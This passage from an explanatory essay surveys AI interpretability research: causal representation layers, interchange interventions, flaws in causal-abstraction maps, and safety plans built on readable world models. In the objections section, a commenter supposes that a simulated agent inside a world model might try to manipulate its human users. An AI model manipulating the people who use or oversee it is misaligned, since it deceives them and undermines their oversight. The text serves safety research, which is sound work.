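A network can learn to do some of that work. *Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026), from a team at Baize Tongjing Technology, adds three layers on top of V-JEPA 2, a network that predicts in compact form how a video will continue. The team leaves V-JEPA 2 itself unchanged. The entity layer picks out the objects in the scene, the dynamic layer uses the predicted future as evidence to describe how each object is changing, and the relation layer describes how each pair of objects interacts. The method is "abductive" because it reasons backwards from a predicted outcome to what would explain it.

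| Test | V-JEPA 2 | With the added layers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting physical outcomes (AUROC) | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| CLEVRER questions | 42.2% | 49.3% |
| Naming actions in kitchen videos | 25.7% | 43.1% |

AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50. The team describes these gains as relative improvements of 10.7, 16.8 and 68.0 per cent. In percentage points, they are about 7, 7 and 17.

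The system with the added structure outperformed the V-JEPA 2 baseline, but it also had extra training. Its three layers learned from labels for objects, motions and interactions, which the baseline did not use. An unstructured layer trained on the same labels might have done as well.

The layers are also only partly readable. In the physical-outcome tests, each state is a list of 256 numbers, so people need another program, called a readout, to interpret it. Readouts detected almost perfectly whether two objects were touching (AUROC 98). They accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in speed, but only 38 per cent of the variation in velocity, which includes direction.

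To check whether predictions depended on the right states, the team deleted some of them. Deleting the state of the object being asked about cut accuracy on physical outcomes from 71.8 to 63.3 per cent, while deleting an irrelevant object's state cut it only to 70.9. This is good evidence that the system keeps information about different objects separate. The evidence for the relation layer is much weaker. When the team deleted the state for two objects that were about to touch, the AUROC for predicting contact fell from 96.3 to 94.9, but deleting an unrelated pair's state lowered it almost as much, to 95.2.

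The team calls these states causal, but they describe contact and distance, which are not causes. Knowing that the pump is touching the water doesn't tell a householder that the pump lowers the water level.

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A model has "generative interpretability" if each run passes through intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without extra tools, and if changing a checkpoint changes what follows. For example, a customer-service system might have to fill in a refund amount before paying it. An employee could read the amount, correct it and let the system continue. The abductive model doesn't meet this standard because people need readouts to understand its states.

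Yang wants several checkpoints but not complete transparency. A network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in its activity. Limiting each direction to one meaning would lose most of that capacity. Yang would therefore use symbols and rules for the checkpoints and neural networks between them, a combination known as a neuro-symbolic model.

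Yang reports no experiments and admits large obstacles. The symbols would have to cover everything a chatbot can discuss, and Yang takes Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, as evidence that experts can't build such a system by hand.

A working checkpoint could also mislead its readers. Suppose a flood model has a box labelled "rain", and its training rewards only accurate forecasts. The network might learn to enter a slightly higher number when the ground is already wet, because that improves the forecast. Changing the number would still change the forecast, but the number would reflect wet ground as well as rain.

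### Swapping activity between two runs

The most capable systems are neural networks that nobody designed to be readable, so many researchers try to work out what a network computes after its training. They usually start with a guess. Suppose a network receives the rain, the groundwater and the pump setting for a night and predicts the peak water level. We guess that it first adds up the inflow and then subtracts 25 centimetres if the pump is on, and that a particular group of neurons represents the inflow. An interchange intervention tests this guess:

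1. Run the network on a night with an inflow of 35 centimetres and the pump on. It predicts a peak of 10.
2. Run it on a night with an inflow of 50 centimetres and the pump off. It predicts 50. Record the activity of the chosen neurons.
3. Run the first night again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recording.

If we are right, the network will combine the second night's inflow with the first night's pump setting and predict 50 − 25 = 25 centimetres. That result would be strong evidence, because neither night gives 25 by itself. A readout can show only that the network's activity contains the inflow, whereas the swap would show that the network uses it. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, an interchange intervention sets a variable only to values it takes for some real input. The combination of that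 value with the rest of the activity may still never occur naturally.

Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted result is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If this accuracy is perfect, intervening in the network gives the same answer as intervening in the simpler causal model, as causal abstraction requires.

A network rarely keeps one quantity in one group of neurons, so researchers train a map that mixes the neurons' activity into new variables, swap one of those variables, and convert the result back into neural activity. The map has to give each part of the causal model its own set of variables. Otherwise, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the network and the causal model could agree under interventions without anyone knowing where the network represents each part.

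### What a successful swap proves

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. They apply Pearl's three levels to the network itself, using a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as an example:

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | This activity tells us whether the model will refuse | Records of activity and refusals |
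| Intervention | Changing this activity changes how often it refuses | Changes made on many prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which got a harmful answer, a certain change would have produced a refusal | A model of what stays fixed in that one case |

A swap is level 2 evidence. It shows that changing part of the network's activity is enough to change the output on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt, or that this part is necessary, because the network might have another route to the same output. A researcher who calls the part "the refusal mechanism" is claiming both.

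In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. Those claims aren't necessarily false. The study assigned each claim a level based on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without intending a causal claim.

Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for many questions about a network's own behaviour. Nobody can recreate last night's groundwater conditions, but anyone with full access to a network can rerun it on the same prompt, with the same random numbers, and change one part of its activity. It is harder to establish what that part represents.

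Some researchers think this matters less than whether a method works. Neel Nanda and others propose judging interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is weak evidence of success on others unless it rules out explanations that would fail on those tasks. For example, readouts built from a popular method for finding features in networks have failed when the data changed.

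### Maps that fit any network

The map between the network and the causal model can produce a false match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers allow any map at all, a network that solves a task will match every causal model that solves it. The proof relies on assumptions that usually hold at least approximately, mainly that every input produces different activity in the network. A flexible enough map can then do the computing that researchers attribute to the network. It can identify both inputs from the activity, compute the causal model's answer after the swap, and produce activity that makes the network give that answer.

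Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in experiments. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about Juana and Kristi that ends with "Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". With a flexible map, they got a perfect match between a simple causal model of this task and networks whose parameters were still random. Those networks couldn't do the task, so a perfect match doesn't show that a network has learned it.

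One response is to allow only simple maps. With linear maps, which can only rotate the activity, the largest model came close to a perfect match only after full training. This suggests that researchers could report how complicated a map they needed, and treat a match with a simple map as better evidence. But some networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow.

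Even a linear map can make a model appear to follow a rule it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly writes "the woman is" and "the women are". Its activity might have one direction that differs between men and women, and another that makes the next verb plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping a man for a woman changes "is" to "are". The model then appears to follow a rule that English doesn't have and that the model never uses. *Parasite Features* reports finding such false features in real models tested on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A flood model could have the same problem if it recorded the day of the week without using it. A linear map could link that record to the predicted water level and make it look as if the day of the week caused floods.

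Philosophers have long debated a similar problem. If we may match a physical system's states to a program's steps however we like, almost anything counts as running almost any program. Geiger and colleagues think we should decide which matches to accept by considering generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee a match on new inputs, but their trained maps did work on held-out test examples. Success on more sentences of the same kind is therefore not enough reason to accept a match.

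We can test the description better by checking whether it helps us predict something the map was not trained to fit. Beckmann and colleagues' explanation of the taxi model's illegal turns passed this test, because they used it to make such turns much rarer. They could not have learned how to repair the network from a map that supplied all the computation itself.

### Safety plans that depend on readable models

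*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes making advanced AI safe by combining a world model, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI system will have only those effects. The proof would hold only relative to the world model. A verifier could prove that a controller keeps the cellar dry in a model without groundwater, and the real cellar could still flood. People who can read the model might notice that groundwater is missing, but only if they already know it matters.

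In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations instead of pursuing goals. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are. The system could also help check the actions of other AI systems.

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, by the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis (2025), has the most ambitious aim for readability. It proposes building a powerful world model, separate from any agent, that people could learn to read. Ruthenis compares learning to read it to understanding a huge body of code while learning new physics from a textbook. People would then use the model to solve problems such as how to align AI systems.

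Ruthenis argues that people can understand complicated things by dividing them into parts because the world itself is structured that way. The shortest complete description of a large body of data should exploit that structure, since it would state each regularity only once. Ruthenis therefore proposes compressing data into the shortest possible program in a language that people can read, such as Python. An opaque neural network would compress the data poorly, because the program would have to list every parameter.

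A short program can still be very hard to read, and Ruthenis expects some trouble with this. No such system exists yet. In September 2025, Ruthenis thought the work might take three to five years, but described one of its three main subproblems as "basically greenfield", meaning hardly anyone had started on it.

Readers who commented on the agenda raised several objections:

- **A good world model may need goals.** There are endless facts to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts, and one commenter argued that only an agent that wants something can decide which are worth learning. Ruthenis replied that people could make this choice by selecting the data. The objection also applies to Scientist AI.
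- **The world contains agents.** An accurate model of the world has to model them, and another commenter feared that a simulated agent might realise this and try to manipulate the people using the model. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, for example by modelling only biology or physics. The commenter doubted that this would work, because agents have influenced nearly everything we can observe.
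- **Others could misuse the method.** A system that compresses data this well could also make a dangerous agent more capable. Ruthenis agreed and proposed to share the details only with trusted people.
- **The plan lacks a clear advantage.** A researcher in program induction, the field that tries to infer programs from data, pointed out that it had studied similar ideas for decades and saw no specific reason to expect success now.

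### Too large or too strange to follow

A further objection to every approach in this section is that a correct model of a complicated world might be too large for anyone to understand. The commenter who raised it cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that a computable system must be more complicated to be a more capable predictor. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too large to hold in one's head, but people can use it because they can find the article they need.

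This is a good reply when the answer is in one place. If the householder wants to know what the pump does, she can read the pump's equation and ignore the sensor's. The reply is less convincing when the answer depends on thousands of parts at once. Nobody could see that 641 is prime by following every chain in Hofstadter's domino computer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point formally. Any part of a network counts as a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but that doesn't help anyone understand it.

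A readable model therefore usually has to leave things out, and people need to know when the omissions matter. Next to the short model, engineers could list the interventions under which it has matched the detailed one. The householder would then know not to use the two rooms' total to decide where to put her papers.

Unfamiliar concepts are harder to deal with because researchers may not know what to look for. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same, when only one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a network might use a quantity that has no name in any language and that no existing test would detect. Forcing such a quantity into a familiar category could give people a clear but false idea of what the network does.

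People can sometimes learn the new concept instead. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Lisa Schut and others in which chess grandmasters improved using concepts extracted from a chess-playing network. But grandmasters have studied the game for most of their lives and can test a new idea by playing it. A safety inspector approving a world model of a power grid may have neither advantage.

The experiments in this section tested readouts, question-answering and swaps, not human readers, so they don't show how often people would succeed. Singh and colleagues' study of agents that failed to make coffee suggests a better method. Researchers could give one group of people the readable model and another group only its forecasts, then ask both what would happen if a timer replaced the rain sensor or somebody sealed the cellar floor.
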